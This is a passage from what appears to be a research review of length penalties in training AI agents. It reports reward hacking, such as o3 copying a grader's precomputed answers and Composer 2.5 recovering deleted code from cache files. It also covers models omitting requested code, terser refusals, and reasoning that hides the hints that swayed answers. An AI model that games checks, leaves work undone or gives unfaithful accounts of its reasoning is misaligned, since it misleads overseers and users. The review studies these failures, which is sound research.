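This formula rewards longer attempts, which makes sense because each attempt ends at the agent's first invalid action. T/N therefore measures how far the agent got. The agent trains on recorded demonstrations rather than a real phone. At each screen, it proposes an action, and a program compares that action with the expert's. If the expert took 10 steps and the agent makes 6 perfect steps before its first mistake, it earns about 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, compared with 3 for completing the task.

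The agent can't raise this reward by taking unnecessary steps, because the recording has only N steps, but on a real phone it could. A 20-step attempt at the same task would have a T/N of 2, so the formula would reward detours. A reference length therefore needs a rule for attempts that exceed it, such as capping the ratio at 1 or reducing the reward for extra steps.

Zhou and colleagues also penalize invalid actions more heavily when an attempt contains many of them relative to the average length, to stop the agent from collecting rewards over long sequences. But they then adjust the rewards for valid actions so that the total matches the formula above. If an attempt contains at least one valid action, the extra penalty therefore moves credit between steps without changing its total reward.

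On tasks of 14 or more steps that required planning, the agent reached a success rate of about 66 percent per step, while one trained with GRPO levelled off at 58 to 60 percent. The whole reward differed between the two agents, including how it assigned credit to each step, so this comparison can't show whether T/N helped.

### Which comparisons isolate the length term

| Study | What differed between the runs compared | What the comparison can show |
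|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Only the reward | Training needs both completion and economy |
| Kim and colleagues, with and without the penalty | The length penalty | The penalty limits the growth in tokens |
| Kim and colleagues, round by round | The penalty, the tasks and, in round 5, the limits | The combined effect |
| Mei and colleagues | Fine-tuning and all the rewards | The combined effect |
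| Modecrua and colleagues | Turn rewards, learning rate and amount of training | The combined effect |
| Zhou and colleagues | The whole reward | The effect of the new reward as a whole |

The studies in the first two rows provide the strongest evidence on length, but both have gaps. Tian and colleagues removed each half of the reward completely and didn't try different strengths. Kim and colleagues tested a moderate penalty but describe its effect on performance only in general terms. None of the studies in the table varies the strength of a penalty and reports success at each setting, as several of the mathematics studies do. Developers therefore have much less guidance for agents than for mathematics on how strong a penalty can be before it harms performance.

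### When more turns improve the result

In *One Tool Is Enough*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) varied the number of turns an agent was allowed to take. Their agent, RepoNavigator, finds the functions that a programmer would need to change to fix a bug. Its only tool jumps from a name in the code to its definition. Allowing more turns generally improved the results, before and after reinforcement learning.

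The limit affects only attempts that would otherwise run past it. The finding shows that some of the later jumps reveal useful code, so a penalty strong enough to remove them would lower accuracy. It doesn't show that every jump is useful, or that an agent with a generous limit should use all of it.

The reward had no length term. Half of it measured how well the agent's list of functions matched the correct list, using the same kind of formula as the F1 reward in *ASTRA*. If the agent names *a* functions, the correct list has *b*, and the two lists share *s*, the score is 2*s*/(*a* + *b*). Here *a* counts the functions in the agent's answer, whereas in *ASTRA* it counts tool calls. The agent therefore loses reward for naming too many functions, but not for looking at many before it answers.

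The other half of the reward was the share of tool calls that worked. An agent could raise this share by making only a few safe calls, so Zhang, Duan and colleagues checked whether training had this effect. The number of successful calls rose, and the total number of turns stayed stable or increased. Turns increased the most for the 7B model, which was the worst at using the tool before training.

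Adding three search tools to the jump tool lowered the 7B model's score from 24.3 to 13.7 when it was rewarded only for its final answer. The score measures the overlap between the model's list and the correct one. Zhang, Duan and colleagues argue that longer chains of tool calls fail more often. If each call works 90 percent of the time, five calls in a row all work only 59 percent of the time. A tool that does the work of several calls can therefore shorten an attempt without leaving out information the agent needs.

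## Experiments on shortcuts, omissions and reward hacking

A success rate and an average length can't show why attempts became shorter. Suppose an agent has to add up 200 invoices. After training with a length penalty, it finishes in half as many steps and still passes most of its tests. Four changes could explain this, and the designer wanted only one of them.

| Outcome | What the agent now does | Evidence that would show it |
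|---|---|---|
| Less waste | Reads each invoice once instead of twice | Totals are as accurate as before, even for unusual invoices |
| A riskier method | Reads only the summary line of each invoice | Transcripts show a different method, and errors rise where the summary line is wrong |
| Work left undone | Adds up 150 invoices and reports the result | An item-by-item comparison of the output with the request |
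| Exploitation of the scoring | Copies the total from a file that the checker uses | Logs of the files it opened, and a second check that it can't influence |

Among the reasons a run might get shorter, less waste and a riskier method are the hardest to tell apart. If the second reading catches a mistake in only one batch out of 500, then in any test of ordinary size, skipping it will seem to save steps without letting more mistakes through.

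As in the mathematics experiments, to show that the penalty caused any of these changes, a researcher needs a control model that had the same training without the penalty.

### A search for side effects

Luc Feron and a co-author looked for such changes in *Side effects of length penalty in RL* (2026), which they posted on the forum LessWrong after a research sprint of about two weeks. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B, on about 2,400 math problems with Arora and Zanette's sigmoid penalty, which lowers the reward only for correct answers. They also left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can amplify a weak penalty.

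The researchers trained the control model for 100 steps with α = 0, which removes the penalty. They trained the main penalized model for 100 steps with α = 0.4, and the most compressed version of Qwen3-4B for another 60 steps with α = 0.6. The largest reduction left output at about 15 percent of its original length. The researchers also tested the 7B models that Arora and Zanette had released.

Accuracy on AIME 2025 did not drop noticeably during training, but each version of the model attempted each of the 30 questions only once. This gives a standard error of almost nine percentage points, so the check could have missed a moderate loss.

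### A coarser method

In the first test, Qwen3-4B had to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens. The only error was "independant". The original model went through the text word by word and was right in 94 percent of 100 runs. The model trained with α = 0.4 was right in 84 percent. In half of its failures, it worked paragraph by paragraph and reported no errors.

This method is riskier in the sense used in the table. The model chose it at the start of its reasoning, so the penalty seems to have changed its plan as well as its wording. When the researchers told it to work step by step, it went back to checking every word. It could still use the careful method, but a user would have to know that the task needed it.

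The evidence is suggestive at best. The ten-point gap is about 2.3 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. Every run used the same text with the same error. The comparison is also with the original model instead of the control, so the mathematics training could have contributed to the decline independently of the penalty.

Arora and Zanette counted how often their 7B model checked its work on MATH500, using words such as "verify" and "confirm" as signs of a check. The original model checked its work an average of 4.6 times per answer. At α = 0.1, the count fell by a third and accuracy fell by 2.2 percentage points. At α = 0.4, the count fell by three quarters, and in the first version of their paper a model trained at that strength scored ten points below the original. Many of the checks that disappeared at the weaker setting were probably unnecessary. At the stronger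 setting, the model had clearly lost something it needed, although these counts can't show that the missing checks caused the errors.

### Code that the model left out

The second test used programming tasks from a benchmark for Aider, a coding assistant. The model received the code of a class, a group of related functions called methods. It had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any code that referred to that method, and return the complete result. The LessWrong researchers ran the original Qwen3-4B, the control and the most compressed model 50 times each on every task.

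On two tasks, the compressed model's success rate dropped sharply. The model wrote the new function correctly, then copied the class until it reached the method it had moved. It often stopped there and omitted all the later methods, none of which needed changes. When the researchers reordered the class so that a later method needed an edit, the model's performance recovered fully.

The researchers conclude that the model essentially completed the task and skipped only the copying. This conclusion is a little generous, because the request was for the full working code, and a user who pasted the answer over the original file would lose several methods. In a tool that applies edits to an existing file, the same omission would be harmless and would save a lot of text. The model left part of the work undone, but it didn't give up on the task, as an agent might under a step penalty.

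This result is easier to attribute to the penalty than the spelling result is, because this comparison included the control. However, the compressed model also trained for 60 steps longer. The researchers then had another model read the reasoning and predict which answers would be incomplete. It couldn't, so a developer who wants to catch this kind of omission has to inspect the output.

### Refusals and ordinary chat

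The researchers also gave the models 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception, and a judge model sorted the replies into four groups: full compliance, compliance with caveats, refusal with an explanation, and terse refusal. Compared with training without a penalty, terse refusals rose in all three models tested, by roughly 5 percentage points for Qwen3-4B, 8 for Arora and Zanette's 7B model and 3 for Nemotron, based on the reported standard errors. Refusals with an explanation became rarer. The rate of compliance barely changed, rising in some models and falling in others.

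The penalty therefore changed how the models refused much more than whether they did. The shorter refusals are harmless if the user wanted a scam script, but less so if the user had a legitimate question about how a scam works, because they give no reason and no hint about how to rephrase the question. The models learned this terseness from mathematics problems, even though those contain nothing to refuse.

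To test ordinary use, the researchers compared the penalized Qwen3-4B with the control on 100 single-message conversations from WildBench, a collection of real requests to chatbots. The judge checked the answers for made-up facts, confusion, hostile tone, and too much or too little information. The two models were nearly identical on all of these. A sample of 100 can rule out a drastic change, but it can easily miss a rare one. If the penalty caused a serious fault in one answer in 100, a sample of this size would contain no example of it 37 percent of the time.

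All the models in the study had between 4 and 8 billion parameters. A larger model might be better at judging which work it can safely skip, or better at finding shortcuts, but the experiments don't show which. The researchers also don't know what happens under heavier compression, because they couldn't shorten the answers further without making the models less capable.

### Whether shorter reasoning still gives the real reason

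People who oversee a model often read its reasoning to find out what led to its answer. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* when it reflects what actually influenced the answer. Shorter reasoning has less room to include these influences, and two studies that used the same kind of test reached conflicting conclusions about whether length penalties make reasoning less faithful.

The test adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D. If the model gives another answer without the hint and switches to D with it, the hint presumably caused the switch. The researcher then checks the model's reasoning for a statement that the hint influenced the answer.

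Arora and Zanette ran the test on 5,000 questions from MMLU, a broad exam of school and university subjects. They counted reasoning as faithful if it contained a word such as "Stanford" or "Professor". The original 7B model scored 62.2 percent. Models trained with increasingly strong length penalties scored 58.3, 48.0, 51.8 and 51.5 percent. A similar model that doesn't reason at length scored 30.1 percent. Length penalties seemed to reduce faithfulness, though stronger penalties didn't always reduce it further, and all four penalized models scored well above the one without long reasoning.

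The LessWrong researchers also tested 5,000 MMLU questions with several kinds of hint, and found that faithfulness rose as the penalty got stronger. A language model judged the reasoning and counted it as faithful only if it used the hint to justify the answer. The judge therefore rejected cases that a keyword search would count as faithful, such as when the model writes that the professor favours D but that it must think for itself, and then answers D anyway.

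The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions on the same model. The table uses invented numbers for 100 answers that switched to the hinted option.

| What the reasoning does with the hint | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gives it as a reason for the answer | 30 | 40 |
| Mentions it but claims to set it aside | 32 | 12 |
| Doesn't mention it | 38 | 48 |
| **Score by keyword** | **62%** | **52%** |
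| **Score by judge** | **30%** | **40%** |

There is good evidence that the definitions explain much of the dispute. The LessWrong researchers scored Arora and Zanette's models under both definitions. They reproduced the earlier scores within the margin of error for all but one model by counting mentions of the hint. When they counted only reasoning that relied on the hint, the scores rose with the penalty. Moving the hint to the start, middle or end of the prompt also changed the scores considerably, and the researchers had to try several positions to reproduce the earlier results.

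The judge's definition is better for determining what drove an answer, because a model that claims to ignore a hint and then follows it has given a false account. But a mention at least alerts the reader to the hint, and in the invented example ten more answers don't mention it. Leaving out the hint isn't always dishonest, either. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests confuse an unfaithful account with an incomplete one, since any written reasoning leaves out most of what the model computed. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that failed the hint test counted as faithful on other measures.

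Both studies also include only answers that switched. If training changes which questions a hint can sway, the answers scored before and after training come from different sets of questions, which could explain part of any rise or fall.

### An unexplained increase

A shift toward short reasoning, which was already more faithful in the original Qwen3-4B, accounted for about 41 percent of the rise in faithfulness in the most heavily penalized version. The LessWrong researchers calculated this share by taking the original model's faithfulness at each length and working out what its average would be if its reasoning had the penalized model's mix of lengths. The other 59 percent of the rise appeared among answers of the same length.

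They found no convincing cause for the remainder. Nothing in the training seems to reward admitting the use of a hint, since the penalty applied only to correct solutions to math problems.

A follow-up test supported the same conclusion. The researchers showed each model its own reasoning and asked whether the hint had been a significant factor. They worded the question two ways, so that admitting it meant answering "yes" to one version and "no" to the other. The penalized model admitted using the hint more often than the original model did, at least when its reasoning had mentioned the hint. This was also true when the penalized model read the original model's reasoning instead of its own, so the difference didn't come only from the text it was reading.

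### Predictable answers and visible influences

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) separates two uses of reasoning that the hint test combines. The researchers trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on competition mathematics, using truncation, the L1 target and the min-max term from *Kimi k1.5*. The L1 models take a token budget from the prompt, and the researchers tested each with three budgets, giving 15 settings across the three methods.

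They first measured whether the reasoning helps an observer predict what the model will do next. Other language models saw a question and the model's answer, and then guessed its answer to a similar question, with and without access to its reasoning. The score is

(accuracy with reasoning − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If the observers are right 70 percent of the time without the reasoning and 80 percent with it, the score is 0.1/0.3, or 33 percent. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings, but the same reward formula could lower it for one model and raise it for another.

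| Model and length term | Cut in reasoning length | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, min-max | 65% | 29.8 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, min-max | 75% | 32.7 | 23.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, L1 target | about 70% | 38.4 | about 21 |

The scores declined mainly because the models had become less consistent. If a model answers the same question differently each time, no explanation can make it predictable. On one task, the original Olmo3-7B predicted diabetes for every patient with blood glucose in the diabetic range and for only 1 percent of the rest. With the middle L1 budget, it predicted diabetes in 91 percent of samples for patients in the diabetic range, about half for those in the prediabetic range and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still named glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. Across the 15 settings, changes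 in the score correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46).

Accuracy on mathematics wouldn't reveal this side effect. The length terms may not be its only cause, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues compare the trained models with the originals, and mathematics training without a length term might also have made the answers less consistent. The choice of length term evidently matters, since truncation shortened Olmo3-7B's reasoning by 29 percent without lowering the score.

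Their second measure is closer to the hint test. They added something to the prompt that could sway the answer, and a monitor that saw only the reasoning had to detect whether it had. In one test, the addition was the user's own opinion. Detection scores, where 1 is perfect, were at most 0.08 lower for the trained models than for the original, even with reasoning up to 70 percent shorter. In the other test, it was a sentence in a medical question claiming, for example, that most colleagues favoured a certain wrong answer. Scores for most trained models dropped by 0.1 or less, but they dropped by more than 0.2 for all three models trained with the smallest L1 budget, 512 tokens. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

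Moderate shortening did little harm but very heavy shortening did a lot, so these results don't fully support either side of the earlier dispute. The LessWrong models shortened their answers just as drastically and still improved on the judge's measure, but their length penalty applied only to right answers. The L1 reward also applies to wrong answers, and the prompt told the model to be brief. Either difference could matter, and no experiment has tested them separately. Lewis-Lim and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a length penalty made reasoning harder for a monitor to follow.

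### Explanations that shrank without a length penalty

Models can learn to skip work even without a length penalty, which suggests that such penalties are not the main cause. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe an example from Meta in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. They trained models to write out their reasoning and then give a verdict on whether a post breaks a policy. The reward depended only on whether the verdict was right. During training, the explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some became little more than "True" or "False".

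The researchers call this reward hacking, though a company that needs only the verdict might consider it less wasteful. Meta also wanted reasoning that applied the policy step by step, which the model did not produce and had no incentive to produce under this reward.

As the explanations got shorter, the share containing a factual error also fell, mostly because they made fewer claims. A developer could easily mistake this drop for an improvement in accuracy. If each claim has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, an explanation with ten claims contains an error 65 percent of the time, and one with two claims only 19 percent.

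The accuracy reward may not be the only cause. Arora and Zanette also saw answers shorten with α = 0, which means no length penalty. In the first version of their paper, the 7B model's MATH500 answers fell from 4,044 tokens to 3,340. They traced this to training software that averaged the loss over the length of each answer, a bias described earlier under credit assignment. When they removed the averaging, the length stopped changing.

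Liu, Lu and colleagues countered the collapse with a reward for explanations whose length fell within a target range. They then added a reward for reasoning quality, which a judge scored against a list of criteria. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the share of violations the model found with the share of its accusations that were right.

| Reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
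| Accuracy and format | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Plus target length | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Plus target length and reasoning quality | 0.61 | 0.60 |

The target length raised one model's score from 0.47 to 0.54, but the confidence intervals overlap, and it did not help the other model. A length target can make a model write 200 words, but it can't ensure that those words apply the policy. Rewarding the content of the explanation raised both models' scores.

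### A length penalty that stopped an exploit

The opposite problem arose in *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which trained a model to watch a short video and list the emotions of the person in it. The scoring treats synonyms as the same emotion and ignores repeats, so extra words barely lower the score and might match a label the model would otherwise have missed. The model learned to produce long lists of emotion words. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues) describes a similar result with reward models that favour longer answers.

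Lian and colleagues tried three versions of a factor that multiplies the accuracy reward and falls once the model's list is longer than the correct one. In the table, n is the number of words in the model's list and m is the number in the correct list. The middle columns show the factor when m is 3.

| Penalty | Factor when n is above m | 6 words | 12 words | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 68.39 |
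| Loosest | log m / log n | 0.61 | 0.44 | 68.05 |
| Middle | m / n | 0.50 | 0.25 | 67.79 |
| Strictest | 1 / (n − m + 1) | 0.25 | 0.10 | 67.60 |

All three penalties stopped the long lists and lowered the test score by less than one point. Part of that drop is probably not a loss of skill, because the test uses the same kind of scoring and so also gives credit for lucky matches. The ranking of the penalties is also uncertain, since the loosest and middle versions averaged 68.00 and 68.05 when the researchers repeated each run three times.

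The strictest version caused what Lian and colleagues call reward degradation, and they recommend the other two. The table does not show a flaw in the loosest version, which becomes the harshest of the three when the correct list has only one word. In that case log m is zero, so any longer answer earns nothing.

In this case a length penalty reduced reward hacking, but the exploit consisted of writing too much, which such a penalty discourages. If a fake passes the checker in fewer steps than honest work, a discount or a step cost will favour the fake, as the theory predicts. A gated penalty can't prevent this, because the gate opens for anything the checker accepts.

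In these cases, how the model fails depends on what the reward leaves out. Explanations shrank because the moderation reward did not score them, and surplus words multiplied because they barely affected the emotion score. A reward with a length penalty can have the same problem, as *ASTRA* showed when turns fell sharply under a reward that counted only economy. But removing the penalty does not fix the reward's other omissions.

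### Longer tasks and shorter exploits

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often agents exploit the scoring when an honest solution is available. Thirteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, released in 2024 and 2025, were given practical tasks such as searching server logs or speeding up a program. One program, which the agents couldn't access, recalculated the correct results, and another searched the agents' logs for signs of an exploit. On tasks run separately, exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

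Thaman also linked tasks into chains of up to seven, in which each task needs the results of the one before. Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. For several reasons, the benchmark doesn't support the conclusion that long attempts cause reward hacking or that a reward for brevity would reduce it.

The length of a chain is the amount of work the task requires. A length-based reward changes how much the agent does without changing that requirement. After training with a step penalty, an agent with seven linked jobs still has all seven to do, but has more reason to skip some of them.

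The jump at length five has another likely cause. In the first four tasks of each chain, the agent can check its own results, for example by counting records. The fifth task is the first one graded on data the agent can't see. Thaman suggests that agents turn to shortcuts when they can no longer tell whether honest work has succeeded. Only chains of at least five tasks include one the agent can't check, so the results can't separate the effect of this kind of task from the effect of chain length. The counts are also small. With five chains per model, the average rate of 8.1 percent at length five amounts to about five exploits in 65 chains.

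The benchmark compares models that are already trained and doesn't vary a length reward. Its other results give some reason to expect that penalising steps would encourage reward hacking. In one log-searching task, the honest route took about eight tool calls, but OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader and copied them in two. If the exploit went undetected, both routes would receive an outcome reward of 1. With a penalty of 0.01 per call, the honest route would receive 0.92 and the exploit 0.98. In a group of eight attempts split evenly between the two routes, GRPO's normalisation would turn that small difference into advantages of −1 for honest work and +1 for copying.

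Harder versions of the tasks also suggest that exploits become more common as honest work grows longer relative to the shortcut. These versions left the opportunities for exploits unchanged but raised the median length of an honest solution from 12 tool calls to 23. All 13 models exploited the scoring more often on them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rate rose from 13.9 to 22.3 percent, and the two Claude models with no exploits on the standard tasks reached 1.8 and 1.2 percent, although increases that small could be chance for any single model. A length penalty also makes the shortcut more rewarding relative to honest work, but whether agents trained with one would exploit the scoring more often is still untested.

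The most effective remedy in the benchmark was to restrict which files the agent could read, protect the files the grader relied on, and make the checks stricter. None of these changes involved length. Thaman found that they cut the average rate of exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2 to 82.8 percent. With the same precautions during training, a length penalty would reward fewer false successes.

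## Reports from the training of commercial agents

Several companies use rewards that depend on length or time to train the agents they sell. Their reports show that such a reward can be part of training a successful product, and they describe problems that a small experiment might miss. The reports rarely show the effect of the length term by itself, because a new version usually changes the model, the data and the reward together, and companies seldom publish a run without the length term.

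*Mitigating the Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation* (2026) shows why a comparison run without a length penalty matters. A search agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning answered 29.50 percent of BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly in an average of 5.41 turns. With an added length penalty, it averaged 4.66 turns but answered 22.58 percent correctly. A reader who saw only the second result would not know that accuracy had fallen.

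The companies also have a commercial interest in the results, because speed and low cost are selling points. Most of the figures below come from the companies' own tests.

### Cursor's penalty on effort

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in agent. In March 2026 it described the training of its model Composer 2, which it built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the reward includes the length penalty

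C(x) = [(1 + kx)^(1−q) − 1] / [k(1 − q)],

where k and q set the shape of the curve. The input x is a weighted sum of six quantities: thinking tokens, tokens in tool calls, tokens that the tools return, tokens in the final message, the number of tool calls and the number of turns.

The slope of this curve is (1 + kx)^(−q). If q is positive, the slope starts at 1 and falls as x grows, so each further unit of effort adds less to the penalty than the one before. With q = 0 the penalty is linear, and as q approaches 1 it becomes logarithmic, like the one Kim and colleagues used. When q is above 1, the penalty levels off at a maximum. Cursor gives no values with the formula, so the table uses k = 0.1 and takes x to be the number of tool calls alone.

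| q | Cost of calls 1–10 | Cost of calls 91–100 | Cost of calls 291–300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 6.9 | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Cursor justifies the curve by saying that users notice extra effort more on an easy request that needs a few tool calls than on a task that needs hundreds. A 300-call task still gets a larger total penalty than a 10-call one, but this hardly matters because training compares attempts at the same task. If every attempt needs about 300 calls, the penalties are about the same, and only the small differences between them affect what the model learns.

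That works only because Cursor leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In a group where every attempt succeeds, the division would make those small differences count as much as large ones, as described earlier, and undo the flattening of the curve. Cursor gives much the same reason for leaving it out, so experience from large-scale training supports that analysis.

Cursor mentions no exception for failed attempts, so an agent could earn more reward by giving up early, as it can under a per-step penalty. The shape of the curve affects when the agent has the most reason to quit. Suppose success earns 1, each unit of C reduces the reward by 0.01, and q is 0.5. An agent that could quit after one call should start a 100-call attempt only if its chance of success is above 45 percent, compared with 99 percent under a linear penalty. Once it has made 90 calls, a 3 percent chance of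 success is enough to justify the last 10, compared with 10 percent under a linear penalty.

### Behaviour that followed

Cursor credits length penalties with teaching its model efficient habits, such as making several tool calls in parallel. This is plausible because the penalty counts both tool calls and turns. Three file reads count as three calls either way, but they take one turn in parallel and three in sequence. Kim and colleagues penalized written tokens, which gave their agent little reason to combine calls.

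Counting the text that tools return also fixes a flaw in that design, which let an agent write less by printing enormous files. However, running a test suite with a long log then lowers the reward even when the agent needed to run it.

Cursor added other rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor use of tools. One penalty applies when the agent creates to-do items and leaves them unfinished. The agent can avoid this penalty by finishing the items or by never making a list.

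During training, Cursor noticed that the model would leave long chains of reasoning in code comments, or stop using any tool except the terminal. Cursor watches for such habits and occasionally adds a reward to correct them. It doesn't attribute either habit to the length penalty, though the penalty could have contributed. If a thinking token has more weight in x than a token in a tool call, the model can lower x by moving its reasoning into comments. Using only the terminal could also lower x, because one command can replace several separate searches and edits. This second explanation is weak, though, because general shell commands became a smaller share of calls in the round when Kim and colleagues added their penalty.

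Composer 2 scored 61.3 percent on CursorBench, a set of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, compared with 36.0 percent for Kimi K2.5. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Sasha Rush of Cursor emphasises that Composer 2 costs much less to run than comparable models. This is weak evidence about the effect of the length penalty, because Composer 2 used about as many tokens as other models. Cursor links the lower cost to the number of parameters a model activates for each token. Composer 2 activates 32 billion, and a length penalty doesn't change that number.

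Composer 2's average score and its best score from several attempts both rose during training. This is reassuring because some of the compressed mathematics models solved fewer distinct problems over repeated attempts, even though their average accuracy held up. The length penalty may still have slowed the rise in Composer 2's best score, but only a run without the penalty could show this.

### Matching effort to the task

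Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May 2026. *Introducing Composer 2.5* lists effort calibration among the improvements and warns that existing benchmarks don't capture it well. On its product page, Cursor describes effort calibration as matching the amount of work to the complexity of the task and working harder on long-running problems. Cursor publishes curves of performance against effort but doesn't explain which part of training improved the calibration.

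The new training method that Cursor does explain deals with credit assignment. If an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the error barely affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a hint at the faulty turn, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates how the hint changes the model's next-token probabilities. It then trains the model, without the hint, to move towards those probabilities on that turn only.

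In principle, a developer could use the same method to discourage a pointless search without reducing the credit for the useful searches around it. Cursor reports using the method for behaviours including coding style and communication, but doesn't mention length.

Composer 2.5 also found ways around its training tasks. In some of them, Cursor deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. The model once worked out the format of a leftover cache file and recovered a deleted function's signature from it. Another time, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party library's interface. Cursor attributes such exploits to the large scale of its synthetic tasks. Neither workaround was obviously quicker than doing the task as intended, so these examples are poor evidence on whether a length penalty encourages cheating.

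The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 second on both time and cost per task, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a DeepLearning.AI article. This independently confirms that the product is quick and cheap, but the ranking measures the model, the software around it and the servers together.

### MiniMax's reward for finishing sooner

The Chinese developer MiniMax measures time instead of tokens or calls. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) defines the speed reward as

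h(completion time / reference time),

where h is a function that falls as the ratio rises. The total reward is the reward for performance, plus β times the speed reward, plus α times a reward for intermediate behaviour, which includes penalties for mixing languages and for badly formatted tool calls. MiniMax doesn't give h, α, β or the method for choosing the reference time.

Completion time runs from the start of the attempt to the end, including the time that tools and helper agents take. *Forge*, MiniMax's post about its training system, justifies rewarding speed on the grounds that a reward for correctness alone can produce agents that are right but slow. For example, an agent might need three tool calls that take 20, 30 and 40 seconds, and spend another 30 seconds writing. If it makes the calls in sequence, the attempt takes 120 seconds. If it makes them in parallel, they take only as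 long as the slowest one, and the attempt takes 70 seconds. With a reference time of 100 seconds, the ratio of completion time to reference time falls from 1.2 to 0.7. The agent makes the same calls either way, so a penalty on the number of calls would treat the two attempts identically.

Dividing completion time by a reference time avoids penalizing long tasks for their length if the reference is longer for them. Finishing a 10-minute task in 8 minutes then earns the same speed reward as finishing an hour-long task in 48 minutes. However, the reward is noisy, because a busy server or a slow website lowers it even when the agent does nothing differently.

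The formula adds the speed reward whether or not the attempt succeeds, so a quick failure can score higher than a slow one. Taken literally, the formula also adds the speed reward at every step, so an attempt with 40 steps and a speed reward of 0.5 would receive 20 before multiplying by β, while a faster one with 20 steps and a speed reward of 0.8 would receive 16. MiniMax presumably gives the reward once, at the end, but the formula doesn't show this.

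MiniMax also describes how training can favour short attempts regardless of the reward. Attempts take anywhere from seconds to hours. If the system trains on whichever attempts finish first, the early batches contain mostly short, easy tasks and the hard ones pile up later, which makes training unstable. Waiting for every attempt in order avoids this but leaves processors idle. As a compromise, MiniMax lets the system take any finished attempt from the oldest part of the queue, for example the first 300 of 1,000, but the system must wait for the slow attempts there before it moves on.

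### What made M2.5 faster

On its launch page for M2.5, MiniMax compares the model with its predecessor, M2.1, on SWE-bench Verified.

| Average per task | M2.1 | M2.5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 31.3 minutes | 22.8 minutes | −27% |
| Tokens | 3.72 million | 3.52 million | −5% |

MiniMax calls this a 37 percent speed improvement, which is correct as a rate. M2.5 completes 37 percent more tasks per hour, but each task takes 27 percent less time.

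If time had fallen in proportion to tokens, M2.5 would have taken 29.6 minutes per task. The other 6.8 minutes of the saving must come from something else. MiniMax mentions improvements such as parallel tool calling, which is what its time reward should encourage. But other differences between the versions could also explain the saving:

- MiniMax serves M2.5 at up to 100 tokens per second and names this speed as one of three reasons for the time saved. It doesn't give the speed for M2.1.
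- M2.5 learned to plan a program's features and structure before writing code, which may prevent false starts.
- MiniMax expanded its reinforcement learning, and a more skilled agent may need fewer attempts at the same fix.
- It added rewards for intermediate behaviour, which could reduce failed tool calls.

MiniMax also doesn't say whether M2.1 had a time reward. The comparison is therefore consistent with a useful time reward but can't show how much it contributed.

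The 5 percent fall in total tokens is also almost no evidence of whether the model wrote less. At 100 tokens per second, a model can write at most about 137,000 tokens in 22.8 minutes, or 4 percent of the 3.52 million total. Unless many copies were writing at once, nearly all the tokens must be text that the model read, much of it the same record reread at every turn.

MiniMax reports better results than M2.1 on search tasks, including BrowseComp, with about 20 percent fewer rounds. This is more direct evidence of shorter attempts, though the same differences between versions apply. The page is marketing material for the model and advertises "intelligence too cheap to meter".

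### Token budgets at Moonshot

Moonshot's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) says that outside complex reasoning, the benefit of longer answers often doesn't justify the cost. Moonshot therefore set a maximum number of tokens for each type of task, and during training it cut off and penalized any answer that exceeded the maximum. It reports a significant gain in token efficiency but gives no figure.

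The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a side effect of fixed budgets that it calls *length-overfitting*, in which models trained under rigid budgets kept giving truncated reasoning on hard problems even when they had more tokens available. Moonshot's remedy, *Toggle*, switches between two phases after a set number of training iterations. In one phase, a correct answer earns its reward only if it fits the problem's budget. In the other, the model can use the full token limit without losing reward.

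The budget comes from the lengths of the model's correct answers at the start of training. Suppose five correct answers to a problem have 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000 and 10,000 tokens. If Moonshot uses the 60th percentile, the budget is about 6,000 tokens. The budget applies only while the model's accuracy on that problem is above a threshold, so the model has no pressure to shorten its answers to problems it usually fails. The budget stays fixed during training, and the pressure to shorten answers ends once they fit within it.

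The budget phase puts strong pressure on the model to stay within the budget. If eight attempts succeed but two of them exceed the budget, those two score 0, as if they were wrong. Moonshot subtracts the average reward of 0.75 and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so those two get −0.75 and the other six get +0.25.

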